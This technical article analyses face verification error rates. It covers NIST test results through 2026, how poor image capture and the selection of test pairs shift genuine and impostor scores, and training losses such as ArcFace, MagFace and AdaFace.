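Wild capture could therefore raise the best software's error rate by anything from almost nothing to nearly three percentage points. NIST could narrow that range by having people check the pairs that every leading algorithm rejects.

### Which way the other differences push

NIST pairs strangers of the same sex in the mugshot test but not in the wild one. The mugshot test therefore needs a higher threshold to reach a given false match rate, and the higher threshold rejects more genuine pairs. This makes the accuracy gap between mugshots and wild photographs look smaller than it is.

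Matching pairs by sex probably has little effect. In a collection with equal numbers of men and women, about half of all random pairs mix the sexes, and those pairs produce few false matches. Removing them at most roughly doubles the FMR at a given threshold. On visa portraits, tightening the FMR by a factor of 100 raised the median FNMR from 0.61% to 2.35%. At that rate, tightening it by a factor of two would raise the FNMR by about a fifth. Neurotechnology's FNMR of 0.23% on mugshots might have been 0.19% with mixed pairs, a small difference compared with 3.00%.

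Matching the strangers more closely has a larger effect. When NIST compared visa portraits with those of strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the median FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 was 1.49%, up from 0.61% with random strangers. The FNMR of VisionLabs' algorithm rose from 0.07% to 0.26%. Both tests used the same genuine pairs, so the choice of strangers alone more than doubled the error rate.

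Wrong labels, by contrast, make the gap look larger if more of them remain in the wild collection than in the controlled ones. NIST corrected some of the wild labels in early 2019. Around the same time it replaced its mugshot collection with one whose labels were much more reliable, and Grother and colleagues report that FNMRs on mugshots fell substantially. Labelling mistakes had evidently been inflating the error rates on controlled photographs too.

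Labeling mistakes among the impostor pairs can also distort the results. The wild test has about 10 million impostor comparisons, so an FMR of 1 in 100,000 allows about 100 of them above the threshold. If the collection lists one person under two names, some impostor pairs will actually show the same person and score very high. A few dozen such pairs would take up much of that allowance and force the threshold up.

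Failures to enrol also widen the gap, because they raise the FNMR and are more common on wild images. The effect is small for the leading algorithms, which failed on fewer than one wild image in 1,000, but large for some others. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's algorithm was among the best on visa portraits and mugshots, but it failed to encode 12.78% of the wild images, and these failures probably caused most of its 14.92% FNMR.

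The August 2019 algorithm from Rokid, a Chinese company, failed to encode 3.54% of wild images and had an FNMR of 8.57%. The version it submitted in December failed on only 0.07% of them, and the FNMR fell to 3.25%. The newer version was slightly worse on visa portraits, so the improvement on wild images probably came mostly from finding and accepting more faces. NIST supplies the wild images as fairly tight crops of the head, which may hinder a detector designed for images with some background.

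Counting these failures as errors is reasonable, because a traveller doesn't get through the gate if the software can't find their face. But these failures are often easier to fix than mistakes in comparing two faces.

Two further differences may make the gap look smaller. The visa collection includes children, who are harder to recognize, while the wild collection contains only adults. People in press photographs are also more likely than visa applicants to appear in the web collections that developers use to train their networks.

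### Results in October 2026

The newest results come from Neurotechnology's summary of NIST's table as it stood on 19 October 2026, when it covered 451 developers with one algorithm each. Neurotechnology takes part in the evaluation, so it has an interest in the results, though its summary shows another developer ahead of it in all six tests. The last column gives the median FNMR divided by the best FNMR.

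| Test | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot against mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% | 2.2 |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% | 3.2 |
| Visa against border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% | 5.6 |
| Visa against border, heads turned 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% | 16.0 |
| Border against border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% | 16.8 |
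| Border against kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% | 3.9 |

The three tests at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 are the easiest to compare. Replacing the good portrait with a second border picture doubles the best FNMR, from 0.14% to 0.28%, and raises the median sixfold.

Keeping the portrait but selecting pairs with very different head angles has a similar effect, with the best FNMR rising to 0.24% and the median to 3.85%. NIST added this category in February 2023. Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST’s new high-angle dataset* gives Paravision's FNMR as "0.0025 percent". This is almost certainly a proportion, equal to 0.25%, because otherwise Paravision would have made about a hundredth as many errors in 2023 as the best developer in 2026. NIST's tables use proportions, and press reports and company announcements don't always convert them to percentages.

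The lowest visa–border error rate is below the lowest mugshot error rate, even though the border webcam pictures are less controlled and the FMR is ten times stricter. This doesn't show that the border pictures are better, because the collections contain different people and, at error rates this low, a few wrong labels or a few more years between photographs can reverse the order.

### Cooperating subjects with a high error rate

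In the kiosk test, the best software rejects one genuine pair in 30 and the median software rejects one in eight, both higher rates than in the border tests. The kiosk test also uses an FMR ten times higher, so the difference would be larger at equal FMRs.

Kiosk users pay attention to the screen rather than the camera, so many bend their heads and some faces are partly outside the picture. Some pictures also have other people's faces in the background. If the software encodes a bystander's face instead of the traveller's, it will compare two different people and correctly find that they don't match, but NIST will count this as a false non-match.

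A cooperative subject therefore isn't enough for a low error rate. When an officer aims the camera, the best software rejects only about one pair in 360, even when both pictures come from border webcams. Each kiosk comparison still includes one border picture, so the kiosk picture must account for most of the increase in errors.

Kiosk results have improved a little. According to Neurotechnology, the best FNMR was 3.94% in March 2023, when NIST's test paired strangers without regard to sex. The best result in 2026 is 3.34%, although the test now pairs strangers of the same sex, which should make it slightly harder. Better software may continue to lower the rate, but it can't recover an eye cut off by the top of the picture. Grother's 2026 talk likewise puts very poor image quality first among the remaining causes of error, ahead of long-term ageing, childhood and injury.

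### The gap between the best and the median developer

The choice of developer matters more when nobody controls the photograph. The best face verification software fails on 0.2% of genuine pairs. The median developer's failure rate is higher than the best by 0.24 percentage points on mugshots, 0.64 on visa–border pairs, 4.42 on border–border pairs and 9.83 on border–kiosk pairs.

The median developer's software makes about 17 times as many errors as the best developer's on border–border pairs, but only four times as many on kiosk pairs. In the 2020 wild results, the ratio was 1.4. A high ratio means the pictures contain enough information for good software to succeed where ordinary software fails. The ratio shrinks when even the best software fails often, because a face is cut off or a picture is labelled with the wrong name. Better software seems able to overcome much more of the difficulty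 in border pictures than in kiosk pictures.

The median can also understate how accurate current algorithms are, because NIST's table probably includes algorithms that their developers haven't updated for years. Grother shows one company's error rate falling steadily from 2017 to 2026 and warns system owners about the risk of keeping old software.

No single test identifies the best developer either. ROC (2024), a vendor's presentation at a NIST conference, points out that only two developers were in the top ten on all seven tests then listed. One of them had the second-lowest average error rate but appeared fifth in NIST's table because NIST sorted it by visa–border results. ROC competes in these tests, but its complaint is fair, because the kiosk results are more relevant to an organization that plans to install kiosks.

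### Searches of large galleries

NIST's identification (one-to-many) tests have also moved from controlled to less controlled images. The main collection in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018) had 26.6 million reasonably well controlled photographs of 12.3 million people, and three smaller collections were less constrained. The 2019 edition, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, used webcam and wild images alongside frontal and profile mugshots. On frontal mugshots, the best algorithm found the right person in 99.88% of searches by early 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. For uncontrolled pictures, Grother tested algorithms on photographs of one person, whose 2004 portrait was in a gallery with 12 million other people. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first,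 with a high score, when given pictures that included a full profile and a head pitched by 55 degrees. They still failed on a few pictures, including one for which the portrait wasn't among the first 50 candidates. Photographs of one person aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that a large turn of the head no longer rules out a match.

### Why there is no newer wild result

NIST stopped using the wild collection in one test after another. The one-to-many test still included it in 2019, but NIST (2020) lists only frontal mugshots, profiles and webcam pictures. In November 2021, Grother (2021) announced in *NIST Quality Evaluations* that the test of image-quality software would drop wild pictures and add kiosk pictures.

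The one-to-one test kept the collection longer, and NIST's table of 13 March 2023 still included wild results. NIST seems to have dropped them by the update of 22 February 2024. Biometric Update's *Accura Scan reports strong face biometric accuracy results across NIST categories* lists seven categories without mentioning them, and ROC's presentation gives the same number. NIST later removed the visa–visa test, leaving the present six categories.

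NIST doesn't appear to have published a reason for dropping the wild collection. It may have done so because 50 algorithms scored within 0.3 points of one another, so the test did little to separate them. Kiosk pictures are also more relevant to government agencies, and algorithms still have plenty of room to improve on them. NIST also dropped the visa–visa test, perhaps because the best software had already reached an FNMR of 0.06%.

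The current one-to-one tests therefore cover a narrower range of photographs than the 2020 tests did. Every subject stood in front of an official camera, though some were looking at a screen. In a separate 2024 video evaluation, NIST tests software on people who never face the camera, using cameras mounted high above them, but that evaluation covers only gallery searches, not one-to-one verification.

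## How uncontrolled capture changes comparison scores

Even the best software in NIST's tests makes far more errors on kiosk pictures than on pictures taken by a border officer. Bent heads, blur and cut-off faces cause such errors at several stages of processing between the photograph and the score. They lower the scores of pairs showing the same person and sometimes raise the scores of pairs showing different people.

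### From a bad photograph to a bad embedding

Before any comparison takes place, the detector may find no face, or pick out a bystander's, if the head is bent far down or the edge of the frame cuts through the eyes. For *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025), researchers at a German biometrics test centre photographed people with several cameras at once and compared the frontal picture with the others, so the subject's age and expression were identical in both. Scores fell as the angle between the cameras grew, and they fell much more for a camera above or below the face than for one to the side. They fell most when the camera was below the face. From some angles the software couldn't produce an embedding.

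The next step, alignment, is harder in a profile because the software has to estimate where the far eye is, and a wrong estimate shifts or stretches the crop. Sony and colleagues showed how much a crop can matter by comparing all the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) with one another. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, ArcFace rejected 1.1% of genuine pairs when it received tight crops and 67% when it received the whole picture. Alignment errors in a working system usually change the crop much less than that.

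Even a well-placed crop may contain too little detail. Blur and low resolution remove fine structure such as the edges of the eyelids, overexposure turns skin a uniform white, and sunglasses hide the eyes. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognize small faces, classes a face as low-resolution if its eyes are less than 50 pixels apart, and as very low-resolution if they are less than 13 apart. A standard for security cameras sets the minimum distance at 25 pixels. NIST's border webcam pictures average 38, so a typical one is low-resolution on the study's scale. Enlarging a small face to fit the network's input doesn't restore the missing detail.

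Ageing works differently, because both photographs may be flawless. The face itself has changed, and nothing in either picture warns the software.

The network then turns the crop into an embedding, no matter how little of a face the crop shows. As the crop loses detail, the embedding depends less on who is pictured and more on flaws in the image.

### Why genuine scores fall and impostor scores can rise

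A small invented example shows what this does to the scores. Suppose that embeddings have three numbers, and that sharp portraits of two strangers, Anna and Beth, give (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their similarity score is 0. Now suppose that blur adds an amount d to the third number, whoever is in the picture. The scores become

- sharp Anna against blurred Anna: 1 / √(1 + d²)
- blurred Anna against blurred Beth: d² / (1 + d²)
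- sharp Anna against blurred Beth: 0

With mild blur (d = 1), Anna's photo scores 0.71 against her own portrait and 0.50 against Beth's blurred photo. With heavy blur (d = 3), the scores are 0.32 against her portrait and 0.90 against Beth's photo. One poor picture is enough to cause the false non-match, but the false match occurs only when both pictures are poor.

In *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, Shi and Jain (2019) tested a face recognition network on one good LFW picture of each person, gradually adding blur, noise or a patch covering part of the face. As the damage increased, the score between a picture and its own damaged copy fell towards 0, and the score between damaged pictures of different people rose towards 1. Among the real pictures in IJB-A, the genuine pairs with the lowest scores mostly combined a good picture with a bad one, and the impostor pairs with the highest scores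 combined two bad pictures.

Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found that a face recognition network gives similar embeddings to unrecognizable faces, even when their defects differ. They damaged 1,000 of 10,000 face pictures in various ways and used software to group the embeddings by similarity. One group was more than 100 times as large as any other and held unrecognizable faces of every kind, whether blurred, covered or tiny. Two strangers can therefore get a high score even if their pictures have different defects.

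Most poor photographs are less degraded than those in the previous example, so the scores usually shift less. The next example, also invented, treats the scores as four bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. Two are for pairs of good photographs and two for pairs of poor ones.

| | Both pictures good | Both pictures poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average genuine score | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average impostor score | 0.05 | 0.10 |
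| FNMR at a threshold of 0.42 | 0.26% | 21% |
| FMR at a threshold of 0.42 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Threshold needed for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FNMR at that threshold | 0.26% | 38% |

A system that keeps its threshold at 0.42 rejects one genuine user in five and accepts about seven times as many impostors as intended. If a tester resets the threshold to keep the false match rate (FMR) at 1 in 10,000, only the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises, to 38%. The fall in genuine scores accounts for 21 points of that, and the higher threshold needed to keep out impostors adds the other 17. NIST and the IJB benchmarks report FNMR at a fixed FMR, so an FNMR on poor photographs can include the effect of impostor scores without showing it.

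### Changing one thing at a time

Real photographs tend to have several defects at once. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, avoided this by using computer-generated faces, which they could edit one property at a time. They searched a gallery of 167 faces with 167 edited faces, about half of which had an unedited version in the gallery. They repeated this 256 times at many levels of contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose and resolution.

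In tests by Cuellar and colleagues, blur and low resolution caused the most missed matches, while brightness and contrast mattered less. False matches were rarer. Their highest rate was about a twentieth of the highest rate of missed matches and occurred near the original image quality, which seems to contradict Shi and Jain. But the tests degraded only the search picture and left the gallery clean, so every comparison paired a clean picture with a degraded one. The result applies to a police search of good portraits and is weak evidence about comparing one surveillance frame with another. The degraded pictures were also edited copies of the same generated faces, so they lacked the natural differences between two photographs of a person.

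Defects can also be compared by how much they affect comparison scores. According to *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024), sunglasses affect genuine scores about as much as shrinking the picture to 37 by 37 pixels. An attendant would notice a picture that small but might accept a sharp picture of someone in sunglasses.

Image defects harm some networks more than others. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes software that uses search results to judge whether a person is in a gallery. With unaltered mugshots, it was right 87.80% of the time using embeddings from FaceNet and 98.58% using embeddings from the newer AdaFace. Shrinking the search picture reduced accuracy more than blur or simulated air turbulence did. FaceNet's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while AdaFace's fell only moderately.

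Kim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LFD*, varied lighting, pose and expression with real people, but used an unusual camera that has no lens. A thin patterned mask sits about 2 millimetres in front of the sensor. Light from each point of the scene spreads into a pattern, and software reconstructs the picture from the overlapping patterns. The reconstructed pictures often have blur and false colours even in good light.

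The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random genuine pair scores higher than a random impostor pair. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What varied | Best condition | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Sad, 0.964 | Winking, 0.953 |
| Head pose | Straight ahead, 0.956 | Full profile, 0.904 |
| Light | Ceiling, front and right lamps, 0.941 | One lamp far to the right, 0.830 |

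The AUC was 0.937 with sunglasses and 0.854 for outdoor pictures. Expression had little effect, but a full profile roughly doubled the chance that a different-person pair scored higher than a same-person pair, and light from one side nearly tripled it. Pose probably matters more than expression for ordinary cameras too. The lighting result may not apply to them, because a lensless camera needs a lot of light to reconstruct a face and picks up stray light from elsewhere in the scene. AUC also doesn't measure accuracy at strict thresholds.

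### Exposure in ordinary mugshots

*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on lighting. The researchers measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 mugshots. The photographs have plain backgrounds and nominally consistent lighting, but exposure varied enough to affect the scores. The researchers set each program's threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for white men, then counted false matches between photographs of different people of the same sex and race.

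| Pairs of strangers | ArcFace, false matches per million | Commercial software, false matches per million |
|---|---|---|
| White men, both normally exposed | 96 | 96 |
| White men, both strongly overexposed | 255 | 166 |
| White men, one dark and one bright | 52 | 19 |
| Black men, both normally exposed | 374 | 34 |
| Black men, both strongly underexposed | 462 | 51 |
| Black men, one dark and one bright | 168 | 16 |

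False matches were more common when both pictures were overexposed or both were underexposed, and less common when one was overexposed and the other underexposed. The drop in false matches is not an advantage, because unequal exposure lowered genuine scores even more than impostor scores. Nobody varied the lighting deliberately, so the overexposed pictures may differ from the others in other ways, such as the camera used or the police station where they were taken.

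*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) examined genuine pairs of women from the same collection. In the 10,000 pairs of white women whose pictures were most alike in brightness, the average score was 3.7% higher than in all pairs. For Black women, the difference was 2.0%. These shifts are small, but an error rate depends on the lowest genuine scores, which an average doesn't show.

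In *On Pairwise Quantile Regression*, Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict those extreme scores from attributes such as image quality, age and hair length. For genuine pairs, it predicted the score that 5% of similar pairs would fall below. They did the same for the highest impostor scores. Their data had about 125,000 genuine pairs and 1.15 million impostor pairs. Poor image quality went with lower genuine scores and higher impostor scores, as in the experiments, and a larger age gap went with lower genuine scores.

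Knowing the attributes reduced the prediction error by 37% for the lowest 5% of genuine scores but by only 22% for the highest 1% of impostor scores. High impostor scores seem to depend more on things the attributes don't record, such as two strangers looking alike. The result could be different, though, near a threshold that only 1 in 10,000 impostor scores exceed, which is much stricter than the top 1%.

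### What the angular margin does

Developers can make a network less sensitive to bad pictures by changing how they train it. Most train it as if it had to name every person in the training set. Each person j gets a reference direction, which the network adjusts during training, and θⱼ is the angle between that direction and a photograph's embedding. ArcFace adds a margin m to the angle for the correct person, y. The training process then tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

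L = −log [ exp(s·cos(θᵧ + m)) / ( exp(s·cos(θᵧ + m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

The sum runs over everyone except y, and s is a fixed scale. Common settings are s = 64 and m = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

Suppose a network places a photograph of Anna 40 degrees from Anna's direction and 60 degrees from Beth's, with everyone else much further away. Without a margin, the loss is practically zero because the photograph is already closer to Anna, and the network learns practically nothing from it. ArcFace adds a margin of about 29 degrees to the angle from Anna, making it 69. Beth then scores as the better match, and the loss rises to about 8.7. To bring the loss near zero, the network has to move the photograph to well within 31 degrees of Anna's direction.

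Repeating this over millions of photographs packs each person's pictures tightly together and leaves gaps between people. The gaps also tend to appear between people who weren't in the training set, which is what verification needs. After training, developers discard the reference directions and keep the network. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (Koutsianos, Mosner and colleagues, 2025) still describes losses of this kind as the standard in the field.

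### Embedding length as a sign of quality

ArcFace applies the same training margin to a sharp portrait and a blurred 15-pixel face. If a picture doesn't show enough to identify the person, the network can satisfy the margin only by memorizing something irrelevant, such as the background, which may make it worse at recognizing other people.

MagFace and AdaFace use the length of an embedding as a measure of image quality. Length can carry this information without affecting the comparison score, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Poor pictures tend to produce short embeddings, presumably because they contain few of the features the network responds to.

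MagFace gives longer embeddings a larger margin and adds a loss term that rewards long embeddings for good pictures. Suppose a blurred photograph of Anna is 40 degrees from Anna's class center and 60 from Beth's. With a margin of 0.2 radians (11 degrees), the 40 degrees count as 51, which is still less than 60, so the loss is small. A sharp photograph at the same angles with a margin of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) would count as 69 degrees from Anna's center, and the loss would be large. AdaFace also adjusts the margin by embedding length. It gives more weight to hard examples when the length suggests a good picture, and to easy examples when it suggests a poor one.

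Kim and colleagues list AdaFace's reliance on the link between embedding length and image quality as a weakness. Length is only an indirect sign of quality, and it could be unreliable for kinds of image that were rare in training.

The whole-picture test on LFW provides some evidence that AdaFace handles unfamiliar input better than ArcFace. AdaFace rejected 44% of genuine pairs when trained on 4 million pictures, while ArcFace, apparently trained on the same set, rejected 67%. Training AdaFace on 12 million pictures lowered its FNMR to 23%, so the extra data helped about as much as the change of method. However, AdaFace did worse than ArcFace on IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000.

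### What web pictures teach a network

Face verification networks are trained mostly on pictures from the web. The public set CASIA-WebFace, from 2014, has about half a million pictures of 10,000 people, and WebFace42M, from 2021, has more than 80 times as many. Such sets show the same person in different years, under different lights and through different cameras, with more variety than a studio could stage, so the network learns to ignore those differences.

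Web searches for a celebrity also return photos of other people, and nobody could check all the names by hand, so, as Kim and colleagues explain, developers use software to group the faces and remove those that don't fit. The developers of the WebFace collections repeated this in cycles, retraining the software on the labels it had cleaned. Some errors remain. Few of the people pictured agreed to this use of their photos, and the creators of two widely used sets, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, withdrew them over the lack of consent.

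Deng and colleagues point out that developers train recognition networks on recognizable faces because they couldn't otherwise establish who is in the picture. Most web pictures were also taken by somebody who meant to photograph the subject and thought the result worth publishing. Networks trained on web pictures probably do so well on news photographs mainly because those are taken and selected in the same way.

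Surveillance frames have not been through this selection. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (Chai, Ng and colleagues, 2023) found that a network trained on high-resolution faces places many very small faces close to the cluster of unrecognizable ones. Some of those small faces still contain usable information that the network hasn't learned to extract. On the long-distance BRIAR footage, for instance, networks trained on similar footage made far fewer errors than those trained on web images.

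Developers can also train on good pictures that they have artificially degraded, but Kim, Khan and colleagues found that this helped much less than training on really degraded ones. On outdoor pictures from their lensless camera, a network trained on ordinary photographs had an AUC of 0.625. Training on simulated lensless pictures raised it to 0.660, and training on real ones of just 60 people raised it to 0.808. The test used 44 other people, but the team photographed both groups under the same conditions, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

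### Quality scores and the cost of discarding pictures

Software can also decline to compare a picture that is too poor. A face image quality score is a number that predicts how useful a picture will be for recognition, which isn't the same as how good it looks. The length of a MagFace embedding can serve as one. Deng and colleagues use the distance from the cluster of unrecognizable faces:

quality = 1 − cos(embedding, average embedding of unrecognizable faces)

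If either picture scores below a limit, the system returns "unsure". In a test on single IJB-C pictures, every "unsure" counted as a non-match, yet the FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 fell by 58%. At a fixed threshold, that rule can only reject more genuine pairs, so the improvement must have come from the impostor pairs. Removing pairs of unrecognizable strangers allowed a lower threshold at the same FMR, which let more genuine pairs through.

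Shi and Jain keep the poor pictures but change the comparison. Their network gives each number in the embedding a best guess μ and an uncertainty σ², and each number contributes

−½ [ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) + log(σ₁² + σ₂²) ]

to the score. If two pictures agree exactly, the first term is zero and the result depends on the uncertainty. With σ² = 0.01 in both pictures the number contributes 1.96, and with σ² = 1 it contributes −0.35. Two blurred strangers who look alike because neither picture shows much no longer get a high score.

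Testers judge a quality score by plotting an error-versus-discard curve. They fix the match threshold, rank the genuine pairs by the quality score of the worse picture, remove the lowest-ranked share and recalculate the false non-match rate (FNMR) for the rest. They repeat this for larger shares. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 genuine pairs fail before any are removed, so the curve starts at an FNMR of 5%.

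| Share discarded | Failures left | FNMR among the rest | People needing a new picture or another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 5.0% | 50 |
| 5% | 25 | 2.6% | 75 |
| 10% | 15 | 1.7% | 115 |
| 20% | 10 | 1.3% | 210 |

A perfect quality score would bring the failure rate to zero once 5% of pairs were discarded, because those would be exactly the 50 pairs that fail, while a useless score would leave the rate at 5.0% however many were discarded. Most of the reduction here comes from the first discards, and beyond 10% the system discards many good pictures for each failure it avoids.

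The table's last column accounts for the discarded people, whom the curve leaves out. Discarding 10% of pairs cuts the FNMR by two thirds but more than doubles the number of people who need further attention, including 65 who would have matched. Taking another picture requires a second or two on a phone and may require an officer at a border gate. For a surveillance frame, it is usually impossible. If the 100 discarded pairs count as failures, as they would under NIST's rules for failures to enrol, the FNMR is 11.5%.

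A quality score rates one picture at a time, so it misses some errors that arise when two pictures are compared. Both pictures may be acceptable but have very different lighting or be taken 15 years apart. A new photograph under better light can fix the lighting difference, but fixing the age gap requires replacing the old portrait.

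## Whether the gap comes from capture conditions or from the choice of pairs

Poor pictures lower comparison scores, but they don't necessarily cause every low score on a wild test set. Software makes more errors on wild photographs than on portraits. The usual inference, that uncontrolled capture causes the extra errors, holds only if the two test sets are otherwise alike. Testers must count errors the same way in both, and nobody can have filled one set with unusually hard pairs. The different people paired together must look equally alike, the identity labels must be equally reliable, and the mix of people must be similar. The networks also must not have trained on more of the people in one set than in the other.

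Few comparisons meet all of these conditions, and some of the differences are large enough to create a gap by themselves.

### Easy and hard pairs from one camera

Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) showed how much the choice of pairs can matter in *An Introduction to the Good, the Bad, & the Ugly Face Recognition*. They used photographs of 437 people, all facing the camera. Photographers took the pictures during a single academic year with one model of Nikon camera, outdoors or in hallways, in the available light. The pictures average 175 pixels between the eyes, about two and a half times as many as NIST's visa portraits.

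The Good, Bad and Ugly sets divide each person's genuine pairs by their combined score from three leading programs in NIST's 2006 test. Good has the high-scoring pairs, Bad the average ones and Ugly the low-scoring ones. All three sets have the same people and the same number of pictures of each person, and each set has 3,297 genuine pairs and about 1.17 million impostor pairs. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, the combined programs accepted 98% of the genuine pairs in Good, 80% in Bad and 15% in Ugly.

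The false non-match rate (FNMR) therefore ranged from 2% to 85% within one kind of capture. Head pose, camera model and ageing can't explain the difference. Phillips and colleagues attribute it to differences in how the face appears in each picture, including light, expression and hairstyle. They are probably mostly right, but they also decided how many such differences each set would contain.

The impostor scores hardly changed from set to set, so roughly the same threshold works for all three. If a test contains shares g, b and u of Good, Bad and Ugly pairs, then

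FNMR ≈ 0.02g + 0.20b + 0.85u.

With the same people and camera, the FNMR would be about 4.5% on a test with 90% Good, 9% Bad and 1% Ugly pairs, and about 36% on a test with a third of each.

These error rates are now out of date. The table adds results from *Deep face recognition with clustering based domain adaptation* (2022), which reports on an ArcFace network trained on half a million web pictures and then adapted with 19,270 unlabelled frontal photographs from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge.

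| System | FNMR on Good | FNMR on Bad | FNMR on Ugly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined 2006 programs, which sorted the pairs | 2% | 20% | 85% |
| Simple baseline from 2011 | 36% | 76% | 93% |
| ArcFace, 34 layers | 3.8% | 9.7% | 25.0% |
| ArcFace, adapted | 2.2% | 5.2% | 16.0% |

Compared with the 2006 programs, ArcFace made less than a third as many errors on Ugly but nearly twice as many on Good. The 2006 programs had an advantage on Good because it consists of the pairs they matched most accurately. Their 85% error rate on Ugly likewise exaggerates how hard those pairs are for other software. But the difficulty isn't entirely specific to them, since the 2011 baseline wasn't used to sort the pairs and also did worst on Ugly.

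*Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) tested a deeper ArcFace network and three others on the same sets. At very low false match rates, results were better on Ugly than on Bad, so the old labels no longer reliably rank the pairs by difficulty.

### Hard pairs from police portraits

The same thing happens with mugshots, which police take under fixed rules. The 2026 paper *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, whose 15 networks averaged 94.04% on Cross-Pose LFW (CPLFW), introduces three tests. Two of them, Hadrian and Eclipse, consist of mugshots with a nominally frontal pose, neutral expression, consistent indoor light and a plain grey background.

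In Hadrian, which focuses on beards, each genuine pair matches a clean-shaven picture of a man with one in which he has a full beard, and each impostor pair shows two men with full beards. In Eclipse, which focuses on exposure, each genuine pair matches a bright picture of a person with a dark one, and each impostor pair consists of pictures of two different people that are both bright or both dark. Both the differences within genuine pairs and the similarities within impostor pairs make errors more likely, as in the earlier study of mugshot brightness.

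The third set, ND-Twins, uses photographs of twins from the University of Notre Dame. According to *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, studies between 2011 and 2014 concluded that commercial software couldn't tell identical twins apart. The genuine pairs in ND-Twins also vary in head pose and mix indoor and outdoor pictures, so twins aren't the set's only difficulty.

| Test | Photographs | Choice of pairs | Mean accuracy | Errors per 1,000 pairs |
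|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mugshots | Police portraits | Random people within each sex and race | About 99.8% | 2 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | News | Random people | 99.79% | 2 |
| CPLFW | Web | Different poses; strangers of the same sex and race | 94.04% | 60 |
| Hadrian | Police portraits | Different beards in genuine pairs, similar ones in impostor pairs | 92.62% | 74 |
| Eclipse | Police portraits | Different exposure in genuine pairs, similar exposure in impostor pairs | 82.81% | 172 |
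| ND-Twins | Planned photographs of twins | Twins as strangers; varied pose and setting in genuine pairs | 71.56% | 284 |

The networks made more errors on selected mugshots than on the web pictures in CPLFW because of how the pairs were chosen, not because mugshots are harder to verify. Random pairs of mugshots from the same source gave about 2 errors per 1,000 pairs, and selection raised that to 74 in Hadrian and 172 in Eclipse.

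Exposure is a capture condition, so capture still matters in Eclipse. Police lighting is usually consistent, but Eclipse was built by searching a large archive for exceptions. Beards and the resemblance between twins are different, because no rule about cameras or lighting would remove them.

None of these figures estimates how often a system would fail in use. The makers used a recognition network to find difficult pairs, which are far rarer among ordinary mugshots.

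### Hard for which network?

In *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?*, the first version of the 2026 paper, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) chose pairs using similarity scores from an ArcFace network trained on Glint360K. To avoid mislabeled pairs, they discarded genuine pairs scoring below 0.3 and impostor pairs scoring above 0.7, then reviewed the rest by eye.

In the first version's results, ArcFace trained on Glint360K has the highest score on Hadrian, 95.65%, with about half as many errors as ArcFace trained on either of the other two collections. This is surprising because a test built this way should be hardest for networks like the one that chose the pairs. The filter may explain the result. It removed correctly named genuine pairs that scored below 0.3, which were among the selecting network's worst mistakes, but could leave in the worst mistakes of other networks. Glint360K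 is also the largest of the three training collections, which probably helped.

The choice of pairs can also strongly disadvantage one network. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023) describes 20 pairs selected for difficulty through screening by people and software. ArcFace did worse than chance on these pairs. The probability that it scored a genuine pair above an impostor pair was 0.12 for white faces and 0.20 for Black faces, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A second network, tested for completeness, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Twenty pairs is a very small sample, but the second network perfectly separated the genuine and impostor pairs of white faces that ArcFace mostly ranked in the wrong order.

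The effects of look-alikes and poor capture can be compared directly in one set of computer-generated faces. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) tested whether software could match a face when the alternatives included similar-looking decoys. FaceNet's accuracy was 19 points lower with the most similar decoys than with less similar ones (75.5% against 94.9%). Covering part of the face, turning the head and dimming the light together lowered its accuracy by 10 points, from 73.1% to 63.1%. The same three changes lowered ArcFace's accuracy by 7 points, from 95.6% to 88.4%. In this set, the choice of decoys affected FaceNet's accuracy about twice as much as poor capture did, though more similar decoys or a darker picture would have changed the ratio.

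### Random mugshots and LFW

The random mugshots provide the fairest comparison with LFW. Both tests have 6,000 pairs, half of them genuine, and Wu and colleagues tested the same 15 networks on both. In the first version's results, the networks averaged about 11 errors on the mugshots and 13 on LFW, and a difference of two pairs is not evidence of a gap.

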